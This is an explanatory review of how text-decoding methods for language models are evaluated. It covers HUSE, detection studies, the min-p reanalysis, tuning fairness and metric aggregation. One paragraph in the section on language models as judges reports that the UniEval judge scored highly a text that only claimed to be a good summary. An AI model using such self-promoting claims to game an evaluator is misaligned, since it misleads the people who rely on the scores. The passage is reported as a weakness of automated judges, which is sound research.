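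One approach to evaluation is to show someone a text and ask whether a person or a machine wrote it. Readers have a good idea of what people write, so they can recognise a text that no person would write. But they cannot tell when the machine writes a normal text far too often, because they do not know what it tends to write.

Suppose people continue "The old house stood at the edge of the" with "forest", "town", "village" and "cliff" equally often, and a machine always writes "forest". A reader who sees one continuation, equally likely to come from either, can only guess whether a person or the machine wrote it, and is wrong half the time. A reader who knew that the machine always writes "forest" would answer "machine" whenever that word appeared, and would be wrong only when a person wrote it, which happens in 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 per cent of cases.

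Hashimoto and colleagues define their ideal score as twice the error rate of the best possible guesser. It is 1 if human and machine texts are indistinguishable and 0 if they never overlap. In the example, the error rate of the reader alone would give the machine a score of 1, while the informed guesser's would give it 0.25.

They prove that the best guesser needs only two numbers for each text, the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the model would. If human and machine texts are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

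chance that a person wrote it = human probability / (human probability + model probability),

so the best guess is whichever source has the higher probability. The model supplies its own probability. For the human one, Hashimoto and colleagues substitute the average of 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how typical the sentence is. On comments from the website Reddit, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each sentence really occurred.

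A program then guesses the origin of each text from the 16 texts with the most similar pair of numbers. Twice its error rate is the score, called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). Repeating the calculation with the human ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, a measure of quality, and the diversity score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

The table shows the results for two tasks, writing headlines for news stories and replying to Reddit comments.

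| Task | Temperature | Quality (HUSE-Q) | Diversity (HUSE-D) | Overall (HUSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature nearly solves the problem in both tasks when judged by the ratings alone, but HUSE shows that the output resembles human writing less than before. The model now almost never generates some things that people write. For example, a person wrote a headline about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, shaking up their "front office", and the model at temperature 0.7 gave this unusual phrase an extremely low probability. The overall drop in resemblance to human writing was much smaller for replies than for headlines.

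HUSE needs 4,000 ratings per configuration, 20 for each of 100 human and 100 generated sentences. It also needs the model's probability for every text, including the human ones, so it suits sampling better than search. Hashimoto and colleagues left out beam search because they expected its score to be close to zero. They tested only single sentences.

Readers can also judge several outputs at once. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) had crowdworkers rate the diversity of whole sets of responses. The workers gave varied sets low diversity ratings if the responses were poor. To counter this, the researchers had workers first rate the quality of one response and then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Sets of more than ten responses were too difficult to judge.

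Neither rating study described above took this step. Contrastive search and contrastive decoding always return the same text for a given prompt, and Su and Xu's graders had no way to penalise that. Garcés Arias's correlation of 0.51 is for repetition within a text, so it does not show whether readers value variety across samples.

### Text that fools readers but not classifiers

Readers and statistical measures can also disagree about single texts, because they notice different things. Ippolito et al. (2019) tested this with GPT-2 Large in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They trained classifiers on up to 250,000 generated and 250,000 human excerpts per decoding method. They also asked university students to identify machine text after practising on ten examples. The table gives the accuracy on 192-token excerpts, where guessing would achieve 50 per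 cent.

| Method | Classifier | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 81% | 77% |
| Ancestral sampling | 79% | 71% |

Top-k sampling produced the text that was hardest for the students to identify as machine-generated and easiest for the classifier. It removes the odd words that help readers recognize machine-generated text, but it overuses common words. About 80 per cent of the first words in its texts came from the 500 most common tokens, while for the other methods and human writers the same share came from at least 1,100 tokens. Few readers would notice this pattern in one excerpt, but a classifier can learn it from thousands.

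On average, any two students agreed on only 59 per cent of excerpts, although the best students were right at least 85 per cent of the time. Untrained crowdworkers did no better than chance. Results on human detection therefore depend heavily on who the readers are.

The classifiers had learned features of particular decoding methods more than general differences between human and machine text. A classifier trained on top-k text was 90 per cent accurate on other top-k text but only 44 per cent accurate on ancestral samples.

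More recently, Garcés Arias and colleagues compared detection with quality directly. Their classifiers used only predictability and n-gram diversity, and separated human from machine text very well in most cases. But across 300 texts, the correlation between a text's rating and the classifier's estimate that a machine had written it was only 0.097, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). Garcés Arias used the same ratings for his correlations, so neither result independently confirms the other.

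Diversity alone had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings of the machine texts, but a classifier based on diversity and predictability has almost none, because it is designed to detect any departure from human statistics and not every departure bothers a reader. Fluent, slightly too predictable prose, for example, is easy to detect but pleasant enough to read. Conversely, some contrastive-search settings were almost impossible to detect, but settings with a large α also produce the broken text described earlier.

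### Language models as judges

Many recent comparisons of decoding methods replace human raters with a language model, which is cheaper and can answer questions about interest or plot. Such judges may be open to manipulation, as He et al. showed with UniEval, an earlier model trained to score summaries by answering questions such as whether a summary is coherent. They gave it a text that only claimed to be a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. The text scored 0.905, while human summaries averaged 0.864. Current judges are much newer and larger, so this exact trick may no longer work, but a judge that reads text can still be influenced by such claims.

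Ding and colleagues compared the judgments of GPT-4, a more capable judge, with those of people. Both judged GUARD against adaptive contrastive search, a related but slower method. Four native English speakers made 600 comparisons, and GPT-4 judged 150 pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Question | Judge | GUARD | Adaptive contrastive search | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
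| Coherence | People | 41.8 | 26.0 | 32.2 |
| Coherence | GPT-4 | 40.7 | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| Fluency | People | 19.2 | 13.5 | 67.3 |
| Fluency | GPT-4 | 40.7 | 35.3 | 24.0 |

People and GPT-4 favoured the same method overall on both coherence and fluency. They also agreed on coherence in each of the three domains, but on fluency only for Wikipedia text. When judging the fluency of news, people preferred GUARD and GPT-4 was evenly split. For stories, people preferred adaptive contrastive search and GPT-4 preferred GUARD.

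The totals may overstate the agreement. They show which method won more often, not whether GPT-4 and the human evaluators chose the same text in each pair. For example, two judges could each give GUARD 60 wins out of 100 and still disagree on up to 80 pairs. The human evaluators agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.41.

GPT-4 also declared far fewer ties on fluency than people did. It named a winner in three-quarters of the comparisons, while people found no difference in two-thirds of them, which is plausible because modern models rarely make grammatical mistakes. A researcher relying only on GPT-4 would greatly overestimate how often readers notice a difference in fluency.

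Against each rival method, GPT-4 gave GUARD nearly the same win rate on every question except factuality. On fluency, coherence, informativeness, interest and story development, GUARD won 40.0 to 40.7 per cent of comparisons against adaptive contrastive search, 56.7 to 60.0 per cent against top-p sampling, and 76.7 to 80.0 per cent against top-k sampling. On factuality, GPT-4 declared a tie in at least 86 per cent of cases. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 formed one overall preference for each pair and repeated it. People treated coherence and fluency as separate questions, with twice as many ties on fluency. Five such scores from one judge may therefore provide little more evidence than one score.

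## How much of a ranking comes from the way the comparison was run?

When decoding methods are close in quality, the way researchers run a comparison can decide which one wins. The best-documented case is min-p sampling. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it gave better and more varied text than top-p sampling. Most of that advantage disappeared when other researchers reanalysed the same human ratings and gave every method the same amount of tuning. Min-p kept an advantage only at high temperatures, where all the methods do worse than at ordinary ones. Rankings can also change with the order in which a program applies temperature and truncation, the length and number of the texts, and default settings that the researchers never chose.

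### The case for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, where their paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission. They claimed that min-p improved both quality and diversity in models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, especially at higher temperatures. Their evidence was accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K, a language model's judgments of creative writing, and human ratings, in which they reported a clear preference for min-p. In the main experiments, they ran min-p with base values of 0.05 and 0.1, but top-p only with p = 0.9.

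Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, using the original data and code. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) says the work began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student came to suspect that all sampling methods were about equally good, and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

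The original manuscript also cited 54,000 GitHub repositories and 1.1 million stars as evidence of min-p's popularity. Nguyen and colleagues got these figures by searching GitHub for "min-p", which returns many unrelated results, and withdrew them after Schaeffer and colleagues questioned them. Several of the conference's reviewers had praised the method's wide adoption. Even accurate popularity figures would be weak evidence of quality.

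### What the human ratings show

Participants in the human study rated the quality and diversity of text from three methods at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, each with a "high" and a "low" diversity setting. The manuscript reported scores only for min-p and top-p. It omitted basic sampling, which uses temperature without truncation and accounted for a third of all the scores. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the omission and added the scores to a table in the final version, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, they did not update the description of the method or the conclusions to match.

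Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether min-p beat each of the other two methods in the high-diversity setting. The table gives each test's p-value, the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed if min-p were no better.

| Rating | Min-p against | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Basic sampling | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
| Quality | Top-p | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
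| Diversity | Basic sampling | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
| Diversity | Top-p | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. But with 12 tests, an average of 0.6 would fall below it even if min-p had no advantage anywhere. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042. Only the quality comparison between min-p and basic sampling at temperature 3 is below that.

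Min-p may still be better. Its average score was higher in all 12 comparisons, and the Bonferroni correction is strict when tests overlap, as these do because the same 53 people rated every method. The lead appears small, ranging from 0.04 to about 0.43 standard deviations of the raters' individual differences. Nguyen and colleagues had written that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings", which needs more than a small average lead. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a claim of consistent superiority should pass every test, but the largest p-value is 0.378.

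Nguyen and colleagues based their conclusion on a single test that combined all the settings, including the low-diversity ones. In those, they ran top-p with p = 0.1 and min-p with a base value of 0.2. In the five-token example, p = 0.1 keeps only "forest", while a base value of 0.2 keeps every token except "moon". Top-p was therefore close to greedy search and, as expected, did badly on diversity.

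A combined test cannot show where a lead comes from. Suppose min-p leads top-p by 0.1 points in the high-diversity setting and by 1.5 in the low-diversity one. The average lead of 0.8 points looks like a general advantage, but almost all of it comes from a badly chosen value of p in the low-diversity setting. Nguyen and colleagues called the low-diversity settings "quite experimental" and advised Schaeffer and colleagues to concentrate on the high-diversity ones.

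Participants also described in their own words which method they liked. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted these comments and found that more people preferred basic sampling than min-p, and that min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p. They knew while sorting which result would support their criticism, but they published their labels so that others can check them.

### The follow-up study

Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding a new human study to the paper. They recruited different participants, gave them 45 minutes instead of 30, wrote a new rating guide and replaced three short paragraphs with one complete story. They also changed the settings to p = 0.9 and 0.95 for top-p and 0.1 and 0.05 for min-p, and applied temperature before truncation instead of after. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell which change caused any difference between the two studies.

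In the new study, min-p beat the other methods in some conditions, such as the high-diversity setting at temperature 2, but it scored lower in those conditions than it did at a lower temperature. Suppose min-p and top-p both score 7 at temperature 1, while at temperature 2 min-p scores 6 and top-p scores 4. Min-p is better at temperature 2, but a user who wants the best text would choose temperature 1, where the methods tie. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that min-p offers no apparent advantage to anyone who wants high quality or diversity.

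They also found what seems to be a typing error. The paper reports an average of 7.80 for min-p with a base value of 0.05 at temperature 2, but the average in the published data is 5.80. That difference is enough to make a weak result look like one of the method's best.

Nguyen and colleagues also posted a comment on the conference's review site acknowledging some of the changes to the paper. Schaeffer calls the comment misleading and incomplete, and he mentions no point-by-point rebuttal in his account. The revised paper still states that evaluators clearly preferred min-p. Schaeffer and colleagues write that new evidence could lead to different conclusions, and that there is weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures.

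### Equal tuning effort

The more settings a researcher tries for a method, the better its best result looks, even if the method is no better than its rivals. Suppose a method's accuracy averages 70 per cent across settings, with a standard deviation of 2 points and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A researcher who tries one setting gets 70 on average. The best of two averages 71.1, and the best of ten 73.1. The best results of two identical methods would therefore differ by about 3 points on average if one had ten attempts and the other had one.

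In the creative-writing test, Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for basic sampling. They reported win rates against basic sampling at temperature 1 of 52.01 per cent for min-p and 50.07 per cent for top-p, but left out a lower result for min-p (50.14) and a higher one for top-p (50.43). Using the higher figure for both methods reduces min-p's lead from 1.94 to 1.58 points, so selective reporting explains only a small part of it. Chance could explain the rest. If the test had 500 prompts, as Ding and colleagues' version did, each win rate would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

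To remove the advantage of extra attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues used a method called best-of-N:

1. Run each method with a large number of settings.
2. For each method, draw N of these settings at random and record the highest score among them.
3. Repeat the draw 150 times and average the results.
4. Do this for every N from 1 to 100 and compare the methods at the same N.

At N = 10, for example, each method's score is the best result that a user could expect after trying ten settings.

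One comparison on GSM8K covered nine models from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama and Gemma 2 families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. It tested basic sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six settings for each of the three truncation methods and three random seeds per configuration. That makes 589 configurations per model version and nearly 32,000 runs in all. The choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 model versions, and top-p was better for the other three.

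Nguyen and colleagues objected that this experiment used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, but Schaeffer and colleagues had copied that format from the original study's published notebook. With the standard format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p did better on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Schaeffer and colleagues also compared min-p's best score with the best score of any other method, and found that min-p's was equal or lower. This comparison is unfair to min-p, because the other three methods together had three times as many attempts. If all four methods were identical and behaved like the example above, min-p's best score from 10 attempts would average 73.1, and the best score from the others' 30 would average 74.1. The separate curves for each method do not have this problem, so they are better evidence.

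The experiment also could not have shown much difference between the methods at their best, because accuracy in mathematics tends to be highest at low temperatures, where the methods hardly differ. At temperature 0, all four are identical to greedy search. Best-of-N with a free choice of temperature compares the highest accuracy each method reaches, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' main claim was about which method loses least when the temperature is high. A mathematics test also does not measure variety.

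Ding and colleagues compared their Min-k method with several others by running Llama-3 8B on four sets of science and mathematics questions, with one setting per method. Top-p and min-p both did best at temperature 1, the lowest they tried, and scored within one point of each other on all four sets. At temperature 2, min-p beat top-p on all four, for example by 62.7 to 46.6 per cent on GSM8K. It beat top-k on only two, and top-k led by 40.9 to 32.7 per cent on a set of algebra problems. These results support Schaeffer and colleagues if each method runs at its best temperature, and partly support Nguyen and colleagues if every method runs at temperature 2.

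Even at temperature 1, the ranking of min-p and top-p on creative writing depended on the model. Against greedy search, min-p won 53.4 per cent of comparisons with Llama-3 8B and top-p won 49.6 per cent. With Qwen3 4B, min-p won 49.4 per cent and top-p won 54.6 per cent, so a paper that tested only one of these models could have reported a win for one method.

### Temperature before or after truncation

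The first examples of truncation showed that the order in which a program applies temperature and truncation can change which tokens remain. The table shows the probabilities of the same five tokens for min-p, at temperature 2 with a base value of 0.15.

| | Model | Truncation first | Temperature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| town | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| village | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
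| cliff | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| moon | 0.05 | – | 0.11 |

If truncation comes first, the threshold is 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.075. "Moon" falls below it and is removed, whatever temperature is applied afterwards. If temperature comes first, the probability of "forest" drops to 0.34, which lowers the threshold to 0.15 × 0.34 = 0.051, while "moon" rises to 0.11 and stays in.

Because temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T, a token survives with temperature first if

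(its probability / highest probability)^(1/T) ≥ base value,

which is the same as

its probability / highest probability ≥ (base value)^T.

At temperature 2, a base value of 0.15 therefore works like a base value of 0.15², or 0.0225, with truncation first. "Moon" is a tenth as probable as "forest", so it becomes a candidate again once the temperature exceeds about 1.2. At temperature 3, the recommended base value of 0.1 admits every token at least a thousandth as probable as the top one. This explains why Nguyen and colleagues suggest base values of 0.5 to 0.7 at high temperatures. At temperature 3, a value of 0.5 works like 0.125 with truncation first, which is close to the usual 0.1.

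The order of temperature and truncation matters for top-p as well. With p = 0.9 and truncation first, the four most probable tokens reach the threshold and "moon" is dropped. Applying temperature 2 first lowers their total to 0.893, so top-p keeps "moon" too. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature does not change their ranking.

In the original human study, Nguyen and colleagues applied temperature after truncation. Their published paper describes the opposite order, which the software in their follow-up study also used. The original ratings are therefore for a more cautious method than the one readers of the paper would use, and they give little evidence of how the published method behaves at temperature 3. In the earlier rainbow example, min-p kept two tokens, but with truncation first and a base value of 0.1, "light" would be the only choice at any temperature.

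The order of temperature and truncation may also explain part of the advantage that Ding and colleagues report for Min-k at high temperatures. The top-p and min-p versions in their comparison admitted more tokens as the temperature rose, which happens only if temperature is applied first. With truncation first, both would keep the same tokens at every temperature, as Min-k does, but the main comparison does not include these versions. Min-p with truncation first would be the natural method to compare with Min-k. Its results are hard to predict, because top-k did poorly despite keeping a fixed set of tokens.

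### The length and number of texts

MAUVE can rank two methods differently depending on where the texts are cut. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary contrastive search (k = 5, α = 0.6) with an adaptive version on GPT2-XL, using MAUVE scores for the first 64, 96, 128, 160 and 192 tokens. In the table, CS is contrastive search, ACS is the adaptive version, and scores run from 0 to 100.

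| Tokens | News, CS | News, ACS | Wikipedia, CS | Wikipedia, ACS | Stories, CS | Stories, ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.4 | 85.8 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 84.2 | 87.0 |
| 96 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 81.5 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 83.7 |
| 128 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| 160 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| 192 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 81.5 | 75.5 | 79.4 | 83.4 |

The adaptive version leads in 12 of the 15 pairs, but ordinary contrastive search wins at one length in each domain, a different one each time. Testing only stories at 96 tokens, or only Wikipedia at 192, would have led to the opposite conclusion.

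Length cannot explain all of this, because many continuations end early and a longer cutoff leaves fewer texts long enough to count. For contrastive search on Wikipedia, the number fell from 1,296 at 64 tokens to 529 at 192. Between 160 and 192 tokens, the adaptive version went from 10.9 points ahead of ordinary contrastive search to 6.1 behind, mostly because the ordinary version's score rose by nearly 12 points. Thirty-two more tokens are unlikely to have made its text so much more humanlike, so the loss of more than a third of its texts is a more plausible cause.

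The two methods also had different numbers of texts at the same length, such as 1,447 and 1,617 for news at 192 tokens. Their scores therefore come from partly different sets of prompts, and if a method ended difficult texts early, those texts would not count toward its score.

The earlier comparison of small and large samples can be backed up with a calculation for two identical sources. Suppose a researcher takes n texts from a source, takes n more from the same source, and sorts them all into K clusters. The two histograms will differ by chance, and on average the two divergences in the MAUVE calculation will be about

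(1 − λ)² × K/n and λ² × K/n.

With these values and 500 clusters, the MAUVE formula gives a score of about 0.97 for 5,000 texts of each kind and about 0.84 for 2,000. A perfect imitation of human writing could therefore score 0.84 in one study while a slightly worse one scores 0.90 in another. Using one cluster for every ten texts keeps the score of a perfect imitation near 0.97. But a sample of 50 texts, like the one that gave the misleading MAUVE scores described earlier, would then have only five clusters, which are too few to separate good text from bad.

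To separate the effect of length from that of sample size, a researcher could keep only the prompts for which every method wrote at least 192 tokens, cut those texts to each length, and compare the scores. They could also hold the length at 128 tokens and compare scores on random samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 texts.

The ranking also depends on which version of a method is tested. The adaptive scores at 128 tokens in the table come from a version that keeps k fixed at 5 and adapts only α. The main version, which also varies k, scored 79.5 on news and 80.7 on stories, so it would rank below ordinary contrastive search in both domains.

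Garces Arias and colleagues also had five people compare the main version with contrastive search at k = 10, and reported a slight overall preference for the adaptive method. For coherence, they give overall figures of 37 per cent for the adaptive version and 31 per cent for ordinary contrastive search. But the adaptive version won 31, 35 and 32 per cent of comparisons in the three domains, so its overall figure can't be higher than 35. The 37 per cent was probably swapped with the 32 per cent given for ties, in which case the two methods were almost level on coherence, at 32 and 31 per cent.

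### Settings that nobody chose

Text-generation programs usually have default settings that apply unless the researcher switches them off. If the defaults include top-k sampling, a researcher who asks for top-p sampling gets both. In the five-token example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 should keep "forest", "town", "village" and "cliff", but a default of k = 3 would remove "cliff".

Garcés Arias and colleagues report this problem in their own texts, which they generated with the library's default settings. They warn that the total truncation can be stricter than the stated setting. Their collection matches that of the dominance test in size, models and configurations, so both studies almost certainly used the same texts. This is another reason to doubt the count of clear winners, since a configuration labelled temperature 1.0 may not have been true ancestral sampling, and some pairs of configurations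 may have been more alike than their labels suggest.

A hidden top-k default mostly affects lenient top-p settings. Top-k sampling with k = 50 excludes about 8 per cent of human tokens, as much as top-p with p = 0.9 and about twice as much as with p = 0.95. If a default of k = 50 were also active, both top-p settings would exclude at least 8 per cent, and much of the difference between them would vanish. A strict setting such as p = 0.6, which already excludes 28.7 per cent, would change much less. This fault could make it look as if raising p beyond 0.9 has little effect.

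Default settings can also distort comparisons between models. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that their classifiers identified text from Llama 3.1 more easily than text from Falcon 2, but they caution that inherited defaults prevent a clean comparison of models at nominally the same setting. For a later experiment with typical sampling and probability floors, they wrote a program that applies each rule alone.

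Nguyen and colleagues found that using several truncation methods together could lower performance, since researchers have so far tuned each method's settings only for use on its own. This is another reason to avoid combining methods by accident.

A researcher can test for a hidden top-k rule by requesting ancestral sampling and checking the ranks of the chosen tokens. In Garcés Arias and colleagues' five models, the 50 most probable tokens held about 92 per cent of the probability on average. If a model behaves similarly when generating text, the chance that 100 sampled tokens all rank in the top 50 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. Such a sample would be strong evidence of a default that the researcher had missed.

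### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Which conditions a comparison should hold fixed depends on the question. To find the method that produces the best text after tuning, a researcher should try the same number of settings for every method and let each use its own best temperature. To find the method that loses the least quality when the temperature is too high, the researcher must use the same temperature for all of them. If users want varied text, the methods' outputs should also be equally diverse when readers compare their quality. The dispute over min-p lasted partly because the two sides were answering different questions.

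Tuning every method equally gives each the same chance of a lucky score, but the best of 100 settings will usually still be one that had a lucky run. A researcher can correct for this by choosing the best setting on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. The range of settings also has to include good values for each method. Testing six values of p between 0.1 and 0.3 would give top-p as many attempts as min-p had on GSM8K, but it would not measure top-p at its best.

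Researchers should compare methods using the same prompts, maximum length and number of texts. If one method's text for a prompt is too short, they should drop that prompt for every method. Scores such as MAUVE also require the same embedding model and number of clusters. A published comparison should list every active setting, including defaults, and state whether temperature was applied before truncation.

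Finally, researchers should decide which comparisons matter before they see the results, correct for how many there are, and report all of them. They also need enough ratings to detect the difference they expect. If readers prefer one method 55 per cent of the time, a study needs about 780 comparisons, not counting ties, for an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference at the usual threshold. Ding and colleagues' human test of Min-k against top-nσ had 142 comparisons.

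## Can several metrics be combined into one ranking?

Suppose three metrics rank three decoding methods as follows.

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A | B | C |
| Diversity | B | C | A |
| MAUVE | C | A | B |

Two of the three metrics rank method A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Majority voting produces no winner, because each method loses to one of the others. Averaging the ranks does not help either, because every method has an average rank of 2. To get a single ranking, a researcher has to add a judgement from outside the three rankings, such as that coherence matters more than diversity.

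Rodemann and colleagues connect this difficulty to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one. Arrow set three conditions that seem mild. The rule should work for any set of rankings, it should put A above B whenever every ranking does, and its order for A and B should not depend on where the rankings place C. He proved that the only rules meeting all three conditions copy one of the rankings and ignore the rest. A researcher who wants to avoid this has to leave some methods unranked or use information that rankings omit, such as the size of each difference.

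### The Pareto front

The most cautious option is to discard only the methods that are clearly worse than another. The remaining methods, which no other method dominates, form the Pareto front. Finding the front doesn't require choosing weights, but all three methods in the circle above are on it, so it doesn't show which one to use.

The front also tends to be large. If two metrics ranked the methods in opposite orders, every method would be on it. If three metrics ranked 354 combinations of model and configuration independently at random, about 22 would be on the front on average. Garces Arias and colleagues call the front hardly informative for large comparisons.

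Rodemann and colleagues add that the Pareto front ignores the size of differences. In Su and Collier's test, top-p sampling scored only 1.1 points higher than contrastive search in within-text diversity, but its text had nearly four times the perplexity. On these two metrics, the small lead in diversity keeps contrastive search from dominating top-p sampling.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum uses the size of each difference. The researcher first puts the metrics on a common scale, usually with

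normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

and then multiplies each normalised score by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues' formula G = Q + λH, which put a price on diversity, was a weighted sum without the first step.

The outcome of many comparisons depends on the weights and on which methods are included. The table uses the three invented configurations from the earlier dominance example and omits perplexity, which is largely redundant with coherence. The weights are 0.6 for coherence and 0.4 for diversity.

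| | Coherence | Diversity | Weighted sum, three methods | Weighted sum, two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −0.6 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top-p sampling | −2.2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Contrastive search, α = 1 | −3.9 | 0.85 | 0.38 | – |

Top-p sampling ranks first if the comparison includes contrastive search, and beam search ranks first if it does not, even though contrastive search is worse than top-p sampling on both metrics. Removing contrastive search shrinks the range of coherence scores from 3.3 to 1.6, which makes the coherence gap between beam search and top-p sampling about twice as large after rescaling. This breaks Arrow's condition that the order of two methods should not depend on a third. A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, but the choice of endpoints also affects the result.

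### Q\*Text

An ordinary weighted sum also rewards extreme scores, although the most predictable text is a loop. Garces Arias and colleagues designed Q\*Text to correct for this by multiplying each normalised score M by a penalty:

Q\*Text = (w₁M₁P₁ + w₂M₂P₂ + w₃M₃P₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃), where P = exp(−α(M − μ)²).

The three scores are perplexity (reversed, so that higher values mean more predictable text), coherence and diversity. The penalty P equals 1 when a score is at its target μ and shrinks as the score moves away, faster if α is large. This α is unrelated to the contrastive search setting of the same name.

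The Q\*Text formula has nine adjustable values. Garces Arias and colleagues searched for the values that gave it the highest rank correlation with human ratings, and reached 0.55.

| | Weight w | Target μ | Penalty strength α | M that contributes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, reversed | 0.586 | 0.458 | 2.579 | 0.73 |
| Coherence | 0.834 | 0 | 1.496 | 0.58 |
| Diversity | 3.853 | 0.854 | 7.370 | 0.93 |

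Diversity has 73 per cent of the total weight. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows that each score contributes most at a level above its target, because the formula multiplies the penalty by the score itself. The difference is large for coherence, which has a target of 0 but contributes most at 0.58. Garces Arias and colleagues, however, read the targets as the levels that people prefer.

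The formula gives the three short texts from the discussion of automatic metrics scores of 9 out of 100 for the loop, 73 for the ordinary prose and 62 for the word salad. The lowest and highest values among the three texts serve as the ends of each scale. This is the right order, and neither coherence nor diversity alone produces it. But the word salad scores close to the prose because a text that never repeats itself gets at least 62, however incoherent it is.

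The fitted weights probably depend on which texts people rated. These texts came from six sources and appear to be the 300 by Qwen2.5-7B and human writers described earlier, in which repetition was the main fault. A collection with more word salad would probably have produced a higher weight for coherence. The correlation with ratings is also weak evidence that the formula works, because Garces Arias and colleagues chose the nine values to make that correlation high. The correlation of 0.61 that Garcés Arias reported probably has the same problem. A fair test would use new raters and new texts.

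In Rodemann and colleagues' earlier comparison of contrastive search with DoubleExp, the combined score and the human evaluators favoured the same method in all three domains. That score was a harmonic mean of coherence and diversity, so the agreement is some evidence for combining metrics in general, but weaker evidence for the formula above.

### A high score for an invented career

Garces Arias and colleagues illustrate Q\*Text with several continuations of one prompt. The prompt comes from a Wikipedia article about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, and ends with "In 1950 - 51,". Headlam commanded No. 90 Wing in those years.

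| Source | What the text says about Headlam | Q\*Text |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled human | Commands an army division, then the whole army | 87.33 |
| GPT2-XL, contrastive search, α = 0.6, k = 5 | Serves in the US Army in Kansas, later advises a spy-satellite agency | 86.69 |
| Mistral, contrastive search, α = 0.4, k = 5 | Runs the military academy at Sandhurst and becomes a field marshal | 77.63 |
| GPT2-XL, contrastive search, α = 1.0, k = 20 | Nothing intelligible | 0.02 |

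The difference of 0.64 points does not show how close GPT2-XL came to a human writer, although Garces Arias and colleagues conclude that the model nearly matched human performance here. GPT2-XL invented its account of Headlam's career, and Q\*Text cannot detect this because its three component metrics measure only predictability and repetition. The text labelled human is also false, because Headlam never held either command. It is therefore probably not from the article, and a model may have written it.

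The scores do not fit the published formula. With the fitted values, the highest possible Q\*Text is about 77.4, but five texts in the full list score higher. The unintelligible text hardly repeats itself, so it should score around 62 instead of 0.02. The scores look more like those of an earlier version of Q\*Text, which took the harmonic mean of the three penalised scores. A harmonic mean falls almost to zero when any of its parts does. For example, the harmonic mean of 80, 90 and 0.01 is 0.03. The earlier version therefore handles unintelligible text much better than the later formula. The two versions have the same name, but their scores are not comparable.

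### The extended Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model builds a ranking from comparisons between pairs, like a league table from match results. Each method gets a positive number called its worth, and the model chooses the worths that fit the results best according to

probability that A beats B = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B).

The extended version also allows ties, with a probability proportional to the square root of the product of the two worths. Garces Arias and colleagues applied it to the 354 combinations of model and configuration in their grid. For each prompt and each pair of combinations, they counted a win if one dominated the other and a tie if neither did.

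This model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these wins holds on two-thirds of prompts, the model gives all three methods the same worth and predicts even odds for every pair. With real data, two worths are almost never exactly equal, so the model produces a complete ranking even where the differences are negligible.

The table shows the two best combinations for each set of prompts. All of them use Mistral with contrastive search.

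| Prompts | Highest worth | Second-highest worth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | α = 0.6, k = 15 (0.0469) | α = 0.4, k = 3 (0.0375) |
| News | α = 0.6, k = 3 (0.0569) | α = 0.6, k = 15 (0.0479) |
| Books | α = 0.6, k = 10 (0.0373) | α = 0.4, k = 50 (0.0277) |
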